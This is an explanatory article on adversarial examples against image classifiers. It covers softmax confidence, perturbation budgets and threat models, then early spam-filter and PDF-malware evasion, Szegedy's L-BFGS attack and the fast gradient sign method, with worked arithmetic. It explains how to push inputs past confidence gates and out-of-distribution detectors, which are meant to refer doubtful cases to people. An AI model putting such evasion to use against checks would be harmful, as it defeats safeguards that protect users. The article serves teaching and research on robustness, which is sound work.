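# Adversarial examples in classification: attacks on labels, confidence scores and detectors

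## Classifiers, confidence scores and adversarial inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output, while a person would still judge the input the same way. The standard case is a photograph. An attacker adds a faint pattern to a picture of a cat, and the model labels it "dog" although people still see a cat. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), also lists such attacks on models for speech, text, video, malware and network traffic. Much of the research uses images, partly because an attacker can change a pixel, but not a word, by a very small amount.

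A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. Many systems use its confidence score as well as its label, and some run a separate check for inputs unlike the training data. Both safeguards are meant to catch the classifier's errors, so an attacker has a reason to attack them too.

### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, x. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. A neural network passes x through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions and ends with one raw score per class, called the logit. The class with the largest logit becomes the label. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) writes the logit of class c as z_c = w_c · h, where h holds the features that earlier layers computed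 and w_c holds the weight of each feature for that class.

Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a classifier has only the classes cat, dog and fox, and gives a picture the logits 3, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 28.47. Dividing each by the sum gives the probabilities 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The label is "cat", and the confidence, the largest probability, is 0.705.

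*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) points out that small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a great deal, because the exponential grows so fast. Doubling the logits from 3, 2 and 0 to 6, 4 and 0 does not change the label but raises the confidence to 0.88. The probabilities also add up to one whatever the picture shows, so even for a photograph of a lorry, the classifier has to divide them among cat, dog and fox.

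A loss function measures how far the output lies from the correct answer. The usual choice is cross-entropy, L = −ln p_y, where y is the true class. If the picture shows a cat, the loss is −ln 0.705, or 0.349; if it shows a fox, the loss is 3.349. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the loss small over many labelled pictures. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes by Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson (2018), describes an attacker who holds θ fixed and looks for a change δ to the picture x that makes loss(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible.

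An attacker can find δ using the input gradient, ∇L(x), which has one entry for each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when that value rises and the others stay fixed. The calculation runs backwards through the network. With softmax and cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is that class's probability, minus 1 if that class is the true one. Here the derivatives are −0.295 for cat, 0.259 for dog and 0.035 for fox. Suppose that raising one pixel value lowers the cat logit by 2 per unit of brightness, raises the dog logit by 1 and leaves the fox logit unchanged. Its entry in the gradient is (−0.295)(−2) + (0.259)(1) = 0.849. Raising that value by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, adds about 0.025 to the loss. This increase is very small, but the attacker can also change the other 3,071 values.

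### The perturbation budget

An attacker with no limits could paint a dog over the cat, and "dog" would then be correct. The definition therefore needs a bound on the change. For a classifier f and a picture x of true class y, an adversarial example is an input x + δ such that

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y

where ‖δ‖ is some measure of the size of the change, called a norm, and ε is the perturbation budget. Stevinson and colleagues use a slightly different condition, f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). The two come apart when the classifier was wrong about x to begin with, since the untouched picture then meets the first condition with δ = 0. Many papers require a correct label on x at the outset, according to Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but the rule varies.

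The formula uses the budget in place of a human judge, on the assumption that a change small enough to fit the budget cannot alter what the picture shows.

Most work on images measures changes with one of two norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. If three values change by 3, −4 and 0, the L∞ norm is 4 and the L2 norm is 5. Under L∞, changing one pixel value by 100 counts the same as changing every value by 100. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives this as a reason to look at other measures. Under L2, changing one value by 100 has size 100, while changing every value by 100 in a 32 by 32 colour image has size of about 5,540. A limit on L∞ thus suits a small change over the whole picture, while a limit on L2 also allows a large change to a few pixels.

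Ordinary image files store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. This is why attack budgets are often written as fractions such as 1/255 and 8/255. With ε = 1/255 under L∞, a mid-grey value of 128 can change to 127 or 129. With ε = 8/255, it can take any value from 120 to 136, a change of up to about 3% of the full range in either direction. Values must also stay between 0 and 255, so a value of 250 can rise by at most five levels, and rounding can erase changes smaller than half a level. To account for this, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, save each attacked picture as an 8-bit image and check the attack on the saved copy.

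A change of 1/255 is very hard to see, but a change of 8/255 is often noticeable. In a survey of 330 people for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), respondents did poorly at the smallest budgets but recognised over 80% of the pictures altered by 8/255, though they had seen examples and knew what to look for. The bound alone does not measure visible damage, and for that reason *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, avoids the word "imperceptible". At 16/255 the assumption behind the definition begins to fail. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) shows a picture of a bobsled in which the attack has erased the kerb and added faint new shapes.

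Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets are a poor match for real threats. Someone disguising malware, for example, does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still works. They defend norms because these make robustness computable in principle, and because a model that fails under a small budget will almost certainly fail against attackers with fewer constraints.

### What the attacker wants and knows

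A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, a claim that a defence works is either impossible to test or trivially false.

An attacker may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes the untargeted condition as C(x_adv) ≠ y and the targeted one as C(x_adv) = y*, where C is the classifier and y* is the attacker's chosen class. In the three-class example, the dog logit trails the cat logit by 1 and the fox logit trails it by 3, so an attacker who wants "fox" has to close a larger gap than one who will accept any wrong label.

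An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from complete to almost none. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and read outputs. NIST divides black-box attacks by what the system returns. If it returns confidence scores or logits, the attacker can estimate a gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the score changes. If it returns only the label, the attacker has to search along the boundary between two classes, which can also work. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds a substitute model, attacks it with full access and tries the resulting images on the real target.

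Researchers grant the attacker white-box access because they want to know the worst case, and because security engineers have long assumed that the workings of a defence will leak.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with knowledge of that defence, and limited only by the threat model. Defences need to be tested this way because calling a model robust within a budget means claiming that no permitted perturbation fools it, and the failure of one ready-made attack is poor evidence for that. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on half of the test pictures, but different halves. The model keeps 50% accuracy against either attack alone, but 0% against an attacker who can choose between them for each picture. The second figure is the robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly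 under the strongest attack tried. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that finding the strongest attack cannot be automated, because attacks must be tuned to each defence.

### Confidence as a gate

The simplest safeguard is to accept a prediction if its confidence score is above a threshold and refer it to a person otherwise. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of a diagnostic network that should hand the case to a doctor when its confidence is low.

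Such a rule is easiest to set when the scores mean what they appear to mean. A model is calibrated if, among 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 are right. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the departure from this. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

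ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here B_m is the m-th bin, |B_m| the number of predictions in it and n the total. Ten invented predictions show the arithmetic:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.283 = 0.19. A gate that accepts every prediction with confidence above 0.8 lets through six predictions, two of which are wrong, although their average confidence of 0.95 would suggest an error rate of 5%.

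A gate needs correct predictions to rank above wrong ones, and good calibration does not guarantee this. A model that assigns 0.7 to every input and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, yet its scores cannot separate errors from correct answers. Another model might assign 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.98 whenever it is wrong. It could be terribly calibrated, but a threshold between the two values would still catch every mistake. An attacker can target the ranking, the calibration or both.

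### Detectors of unusual inputs

Confidence compares the known classes with one another, so it is a poor guide to whether the input belongs to any of them. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from somewhere else, like the lorry shown to the classifier of cats, dogs and foxes. An OOD detector tries to tell the two apart so that the system can fall back on a cautious default when an input is OOD. The system could also defer to human judgment, as *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) suggests.

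Most detectors compute a score s(x) for how unusual the input is and flag the input when the score exceeds a threshold c. The simplest score is the negative of the classifier's confidence. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) gives the rule for this score as −max_k f_k(x) > c, where f_k(x) is the probability of class k.

In a small example, four normal inputs have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four unusual ones have scores of 0.45, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.7 raises no false alarm but misses the unusual input at 0.45. A threshold of 0.4 catches all four unusual inputs but raises a false alarm on the normal input at 0.6. No threshold classifies all eight inputs correctly, and which of these two is better depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

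AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. For each threshold, the curve plots the share of unusual inputs caught against the share of normal inputs flagged. The area under it equals the chance that a random unusual input scores higher than a random normal one. The eight scores form 16 pairs of one unusual and one normal input, and the unusual input scores higher in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 94%. Random guessing gives 50%. AUROC can also measure how well confidence scores separate correct predictions from wrong ones.

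A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless in practice when unusual inputs are rare. If one input in 1,000 is unusual, and the detector catches 95% of those while flagging 5% of normal inputs, about 98% of its alarms are false. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC together with the share of normal inputs that a detector flags when it is set to catch 95% of unusual ones.

### One method for all three targets

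The label, the confidence and the detector's score are all computed from x. If h(x) is any number produced in these calculations, then for a small change δ, h(x + δ) ≈ h(x) + ∇h(x) · δ, so an attacker can use the gradient to find which way to change each pixel to raise or lower h. Khanmohammadi and colleagues take this for granted when they write, "With white-box gradients one can move any differentiable quantity". In the single-pixel example above, raising the brightness increases the loss at a rate of 0.849 per unit of brightness and lowers the confidence at a rate of 0.599. If the detector's score is the negative of the largest logit, it rises at a rate of 2.

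A classifier's label jumps from "cat" to "dog" at a boundary and is constant everywhere else, so its gradient is useless to an attacker. The same is true of "accept or refer" and "flag or pass" decisions. The attacker instead uses the gradient of the smooth number behind each decision: the loss for the label, the probability for the gate, and the score for the detector. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe this substitution for detectors, where the gradient of the out-of-distribution (OOD) score replaces the gradient of the loss. The attacker's constraints also depend on the target. Someone attacking the confidence may want to keep the label unchanged, and someone attacking the detector may start from a picture of a lorry and lower its OOD score until the system accepts it.

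A moderate shift in scores can make a detector worse than guessing. Suppose an attacker can, within the budget, raise each of the four normal scores above by 0.3 and lower each of the four unusual ones by the same amount. At the threshold of 0.7, the detector then flags one normal input and none of the unusual ones, and the AUROC falls from 94% to 37.5%.

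## How adversarial examples were discovered

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the study of attacks on machine learning to 2004, nine years before anyone reported adversarial examples for deep image classifiers. The first targets were spam filters. Spammers were already adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation, and researchers began to ask how effective these tricks could be if an attacker used them systematically.

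### Spam filtering as a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues described spam filtering as a game between the filter's designer and a spammer. The designer gains from correct decisions and loses from wrong ones. The spammer gains when a spam message gets through and loses something with every change made to it.

The filter in their study was naive Bayes, then the standard method, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. It gives each word a score, the logarithm of how many times more likely the word is to appear in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a message scores 5 above the threshold, and the spammer knows three words more common in legitimate mail, with scores of −2.5, −2 and −1. Adding all three lowers the total by 5.5, and the message gets through. Dalvi and colleagues assign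 a cost to each change and call the lowest-cost set of changes that works the "minimum cost camouflage". If every added word has the same cost, the spammer can find it by adding the words with the most negative scores first.

They tested this on 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. With the mildest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, naive Bayes missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms. The designer countered with a filter that, for each incoming message, adds up the probabilities of the other spam messages a spammer would have turned into it. This filter missed 93 spam messages with added words and 164 with synonyms.

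These results overstate how well the defence works, because the designer knew the spammer's costs exactly and the spammer did not expect the filter to change. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep responding to each other, the sides never settled on fixed strategies. Innocent words that the spammer used in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and they became innocent again.

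Dalvi's spammer knows everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought this unrealistic and studied an attacker who can only send messages to a test account and see which ones arrive. The attacker wants a message x of minimal adversarial cost:

MAC = min a(x) over all x with c(x) = 0

Here c(x) = 0 means that the filter passes x. In the spam experiments, a(x) is the number of words by which x differs from the spammer's ideal message.

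Lowd and Meek's attack on a linear filter, one that adds up fixed word weights, starts with a legitimate message that passes the filter but differs in many words from the spam the attacker ideally wants to send. The attacker undoes these differences one at a time, keeping each change if the message still passes, then tries to replace any two remaining differences with a single new one. They proved that when neither step helps any more, the message differs from the ideal spam in at most twice as many words as necessary to pass the filter.

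They tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the attacker needed a median of 23 word changes against a naive Bayes filter and 10 against a maximum entropy filter, another linear model. It sent a median of 261,000 test messages against the first and 119,000 against the second. Restricting the attacker to the 1,000 most common words reduced the median number of test messages to 25,000 and 10,000, but required a few more word changes. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker could not begin its search because it found no word that could change the filter's decision, which were 16.3% of runs for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy.

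### Following the gradient

A linear filter gives each word the same weight whatever else the message contains, which makes the best changes easy to find. Biggio and Roli recall a growing belief around 2010 that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. They cite a detector of malicious PDF files that Šrndić and Laskov published in 2013. Šrndić and Laskov's most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files, which they attributed to the classifier's nonlinear transformation. According to Biggio and Roli, the attack was in effect one for linear classifiers, so the result was little evidence of what a better attack could do.

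The two groups then worked together on such an attack. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, consider a classifier that computes a score g(x) and flags x as malicious when g(x) is zero or more. From a malicious file x⁰, the attacker looks for the file x that solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

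where d measures the amount of change and d_max is the attacker's budget. The attacker computes the gradient of g, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score, returns to the permitted region if the step has left it, and repeats. Biggio and colleagues wanted g as low as possible within the budget. An attack that only just succeeds is easy to stop, since the defender can move the threshold a little.

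Their targets included support vector machines (SVMs), which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. A linear SVM draws a flat boundary, while an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel can draw a curved one. The classifiers counted keywords in PDF files, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removal might corrupt the file. With the threshold set to flag 0.5% of harmless files, 5 to 10 added keywords almost always got a malicious file past the linear SVM. The RBF SVM was somewhat harder to evade, but it also failed as the attacker was allowed to add more keywords.

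Neural networks at first seemed much more robust because g was almost flat far from the boundary, so the gradient gave the attacker no direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the objective that rewards resemblance to known harmless files. This led the search off the flat region, and many more attacks succeeded. The networks' apparent robustness was an accidental form of what researchers later called gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but an attack fails because it lacks a useful gradient.

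Biggio and colleagues also showed that an attacker did not need the target's parameters. They trained a substitute classifier on just 100 files, labeled by the target, and attacked the substitute. The resulting files got past the target only slightly less often than files made with full knowledge of it.

They also attacked a linear SVM that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, to show how the method changes an image. The altered 3 looked only faintly like a 7, but the SVM reliably classified it as a 7.

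### The smallest change to a picture

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues came to the subject while studying what deep networks had learned. In the first part of *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013), they examine whether single units in a network stand for recognisable features. Biggio and Roli report that the group then looked for the smallest changes that would make a network mislabel an image, and expected the background or the shape of the object to change. The changes they found were almost invisible. They called the altered images "adversarial examples".

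For an image x with m pixel values and a wrong label l that the attacker chooses, the problem is to

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^m

The second condition keeps every pixel value within its valid range. The problem has the same form as Lowd and Meek's, with the L2 norm in place of the word count and the label l in place of "legitimate".

Since the label gives no useful gradient, Szegedy and colleagues replaced the first condition with a penalty:

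minimise c|δ| + loss(x + δ, l) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^m

The loss is calculated for the label the attacker wants, so the attacker lowers it. The number c sets how heavily changes to the image are penalised. For a given c, they solved the problem with box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimisation method that keeps each pixel value within bounds and uses the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the function curves. They then searched over c for the smallest change that still produced the label l.

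Suppose there are two classes, and the logit of the wanted class trails the other by 2 but gains 4 on it for each unit of L2 distance in the best direction. The label then changes at a distance of 0.5. With c = 3, the penalty on distance is so large that the minimum lies at 0.23, before the label changes. With c = 1 the minimum lies at 0.77, well past the boundary, and with c = 1.9 it lies at 0.53. The search should therefore end just below c = 2, at the largest value that still changes the label. Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the smallest such c, which does not fit their own formula and is probably a slip. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) repeats it.

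The penalty method gives the exact answer if the loss is convex, meaning it has a single valley. A neural network's loss is not convex, so L-BFGS may settle in a valley that is not the deepest. The distances Szegedy and colleagues report are therefore upper limits, and smaller changes may exist.

### Ostriches and digits

The method Szegedy and colleagues used worked on every sample they tried, for every network. One network was AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built in 2012 and trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. After the attack, it labelled picture after picture "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. The average over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. They randomly selected the examples they printed.

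Most of the measurements used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Two networks with two hidden layers misclassified about 1.6% of ordinary test digits. Average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 reduced their accuracy on the training images to 0%. A distortion of 0.062 had the same effect on a linear classifier with a 7.4% test error, so the networks with hidden layers were more accurate but hardly more difficult to attack. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, raised the distortion needed for a linear classifier to 0.14, but also raised its test error to 20%.

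Random noise did far less damage. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than the adversarial distortion, caused no errors on the training images in either network. In another test, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

Geometry accounts for much of the difference. A distortion of 0.063 over 784 pixels has an L2 norm of 0.063 × √784, or about 1.8, all of it in the direction the attacker chose. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 has an L2 norm of about 28, but it is spread over 784 independent directions, and its component along any one of them is typically about 1. So even this heavy noise usually moves the image less in the attacker's direction than the attack does.

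### Examples that fool other networks

Szegedy and colleagues next tested the altered images on models that had not been used to make them. The table gives some of the results, showing the share of images each model got wrong. The autoencoder is a network whose first layer learned to reconstruct digits before a classifier was added on top.

| Images | Linear classifier | Network, 100 + 100 units | Network, 200 + 200 units | Autoencoder |
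|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for the linear classifier | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Made for the 100 + 100 network | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| Made for the 200 + 200 network | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Made for the autoencoder | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Unaltered training images | 6.7% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |

Images made for the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, although stronger random noise never did. Images made for the smaller network fooled the larger one only 6.6% of the time. The linear classifier was the easiest to fool with other models' images, but it already got 6.7% of unaltered images wrong. Szegedy and colleagues speak of "a relatively large fraction" of shared errors, which fits some pairs of models much better than others.

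All these models had been trained on the same images, which might have been why they shared errors. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and a third network on the second, then made adversarial examples from test images. Examples made for one of the first two networks fooled the other 26.2% of the time, but fooled the third network only 5.9% of the time. Random noise of similar size gave the third network an error rate of 2.4%, so the adversarial examples still had a small effect on it.

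Enlarging the same distortions to a size of 0.1 raised the error rate of the network trained on different digits to 43%, while random noise of that size produced an error rate of 2.7%. An image changed as little as possible lies just across one network's decision boundary, so it won't fool another network whose boundary is slightly further out. The results with larger distortions show that the two networks were vulnerable in similar directions, even though they shared no training images.

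### A bound on each layer

Szegedy and colleagues also asked how much a network could magnify a small change. For layer k, they looked for a number L_k such that

‖φ_k(x) − φ_k(x + δ)‖ ≤ L_k ‖δ‖

for every input x and change δ, where φ_k(x) is the layer's output. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and sets negative results to zero, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector will serve as L_k. Multiplying the bounds of all layers gives a bound for the whole network.

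The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers of AlexNet, which apply the same small filters across the image, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers that follow. The first bound is above 1, so small changes can start to grow in the first layer. The product of all eight is about 790,000, but this is a poor guide to how much changes grow in practice. A change would grow that much only if it left each layer in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. Szegedy and colleagues noted that small bounds would rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not prove that they exist. They suggested penalising large bounds in training. The bounds also do not explain why different networks share adversarial examples.

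### Why the result surprised people

A network that classifies 98% of unseen digits correctly seems to have learned a rule that also holds for images very close to each digit. Szegedy and colleagues describe the usual assumption that a network should give the correct class a high probability for any image close enough to a training image. Many older methods build in this smoothness. For example, an SVM with an RBF kernel scores an input using its distances from stored training examples. The interesting claim about deep networks had been that they could also generalise to distant inputs, such as the same object from another viewpoint, while people took generalisation to nearby inputs for granted.

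A classifier with high test accuracy can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. Test images come from the same source as the training images, so an accuracy of 98% describes performance on typical images from that source. An attacker searches around one image for the worst point within reach, which random sampling from the source may almost never produce.

Szegedy and colleagues first suggested that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. They compared them to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line, although a number drawn at random from an interval has zero probability of being rational. If so, a network could do well on test images and still have an adversarial example near almost every one. They said they did not know how often such examples occur.

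The comparison with the rational numbers cannot be exact, because adversarial examples fill regions with some volume and the rational numbers have none. A network's logits vary continuously with the pixels, so if the wrong class is ahead at one point, it is also ahead in a small region around that point. The shared errors are a greater problem for the pocket explanation. If the pockets were accidents of one network's training, a network trained on different digits should have had its own pockets elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues themselves concluded that adversarial examples were "somewhat universal", and researchers soon proposed other explanations.

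### Discovery or rediscovery

Szegedy and colleagues cite 13 works, none of which deals with evading spam filters or malware detectors. In *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) complain that later papers on deep networks also seem unaware of this earlier research, and that they neglect threat models as a result. Yan and Yin still call the L-BFGS method the first milestone among adversarial attacks.

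Biggio and Roli have a strong case that security researchers developed the methods first. Before Szegedy's paper appeared, these researchers had published attacks on trained classifiers, a way to follow the gradient of a nonlinear classifier, and attacks that used a substitute model. Dalvi's camouflage and Lowd and Meek's minimal cost are both minimal perturbations, counted in words, although Serban and colleagues write that the early work had not yet adopted that notion. The 2013 paper names a linear SVM for its attack on handwritten digits and reports its nonlinear results for PDF files, so Biggio and Roli are wrong to describe the digit attack as one on nonlinear learners. Biggio and colleagues say that a 2002 technique by Golland for interpreting classifiers inspired their use of gradients.

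Szegedy and colleagues had largely rediscovered an existing attack, but the weakness it revealed in image classifiers was new. Anyone reading a spam message can see 20 extra words, and it is easy to understand why they fool a filter that counts words. The changes to the AlexNet pictures were invisible, yet they fooled one of the best networks of the day. Szegedy's examples also transferred between networks that differed in size and shared no training images, whereas Biggio's substitute was the same type of classifier as its target and learned from the target's own labels. Serban and colleagues point out that the earlier work had attacked systems built for security, while after 2013 researchers worried about any use of machine learning.

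The two groups' work also led to different ideas of what an attacker wants. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would cause an error because they were studying how sensitive networks are, and many later papers defined adversarial examples partly by how small the change is. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception in security, since an attacker will make the largest change allowed in order to make the error as confident as possible. Szegedy and colleagues' results support this view, since their smallest distortions fooled the network trained on different digits 5.9% of the time and the enlarged ones fooled it 43% of the time.

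## The fast gradient sign method

The L-BFGS attack of 2013 solves an optimisation problem for each image and repeats it for many values of the penalty c. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced this search with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss once, then moves every pixel value by the full budget ε, upwards if its entry in the gradient is positive and downwards if it is negative. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this method as the best attack on a linear model, then applied it to neural networks.

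### Many small changes to a linear score

A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, so its score is w · x. If the attacker adds a change η to the picture, the score becomes w · x + w · η. The second part is a sum of terms w_i η_i, one for each pixel value. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can choose each η_i freely between −ε and ε. The term w_i η_i is largest when η_i = ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one, and it then equals ε|w_i|. The best change to the whole picture is therefore

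η = ε · sign(w), which gives w · η = ε Σ_i |w_i| = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues print the change as sign(w) and leave out the ε, although their result includes it. With weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a budget of 0.1, the best changes are 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, and the score rises by 0.35.

If the n weights have an average size of m, the score rises by εmn. This grows with the number of pixel values, even though no single value moves by more than ε. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each value by 1/255, or one grey level. Each change shifts the score by about 0.00004, and together they shift it by 5.9. If the attacker picked the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the total shift would typically be about 0.015, which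 is smaller by a factor of about 388, the square root of 150,528.

A two-class model turns its score s into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). A score of 2.94 gives a probability of 95%. Lowering the score by 5.9 gives −2.96 and a probability of 5%, so the label flips and the model now gives the wrong class a probability of 95%. The random pattern would change the original 95% by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

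An 8-bit image file discards any detail finer than one grey level, so Goodfellow and colleagues argue that changes that small should not affect a classifier's output. A linear model's output still changes if enough of them align with its weights.

The attacker's shift grows in proportion to n only if the weights stay the same size in larger models. If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, which would keep the scores of random inputs in the same range, the shift grows only with √n.

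### From a linear score to a network

A neural network's loss J is not linear in the pixel values, but for a small change η it rises by approximately η · ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y). The problem is then the same as before, with the gradient in place of the weights, and the solution is FGSM:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

If the approximation holds, the loss rises by ε‖∇ₓJ‖₁.

Goodfellow and colleagues had a reason to expect the linear approximation to hold beyond tiny changes to the input. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is exactly linear as long as the same units stay active. Designers chose these units because they make networks easy to train.

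The attacker first runs the picture through the network to get the loss (the forward pass), then runs a backward pass to get the input gradient. The attacker keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, multiplies it by ε, adds the result to the picture and clips the values to the valid range. The table shows these steps for four invented pixel values, with ε = 8/255, or about 0.031.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
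|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0.500 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0.400 |
| Gradient | 0.849 | 0.200 | −0.003 | 0 |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| After the step | 0.531 | 1.011 | −0.011 | 0.400 |
| After clipping | 0.531 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.400 |

The third value moves as far as the first, although its derivative is almost 300 times smaller. The fourth does not move because its derivative is zero. Clipping reduces the expected rise in the loss from 0.033 to 0.031.

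The attack also needs a label y. An attacker who does not know the true label can use the one the network predicts for the original image. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) includes this variant in its comparison of one-step attacks.

### The L2 and targeted versions

The sign is the right choice for an L∞ budget because this budget limits each pixel value separately. Moving one value by less than ε leaves nothing extra for the others, so even a value with a tiny derivative should move all the way. An L2 budget is shared among the values, and the attacker does best to spend more of it where the derivative is larger. The optimal step then follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε:

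x_adv = x + ε · ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₂

The expected rise in the loss is ε‖∇ₓJ‖₂. For a gradient with entries 10, 1, 1 and 1, the table gives the expected rise for each kind of step when it uses the full budget of 1.

| Step | L∞ budget of 1 | L2 budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the gradient | 13.0 | 6.5 |
| Scaled gradient | 10.3 | 10.1 |

Under a budget on the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker should spend everything on the single value with the largest derivative.

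Some descriptions confuse these steps. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, lists a "fast gradient value" method, which adds the raw gradient and so puts no limit on the change to any one pixel. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) give almost the same formula in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, a guide to a software library of attacks, but call it the fast gradient sign method. Their formula multiplies the gradient by ε, so ε no longer bounds the change, which also depends on the size of the gradient.

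FGSM moves almost every value by ε instead of searching for the smallest change that works. The L2 size of the change is therefore close to ε√n, unless many derivatives are zero or clipping removes part of the step. For an MNIST digit with ε = 0.25, ε√n is 7, about four times the average distance of 1.8 in the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues.

A targeted attack lowers the loss for the wrong label y* that the attacker wants, so the sign in front of the step changes:

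x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y*))

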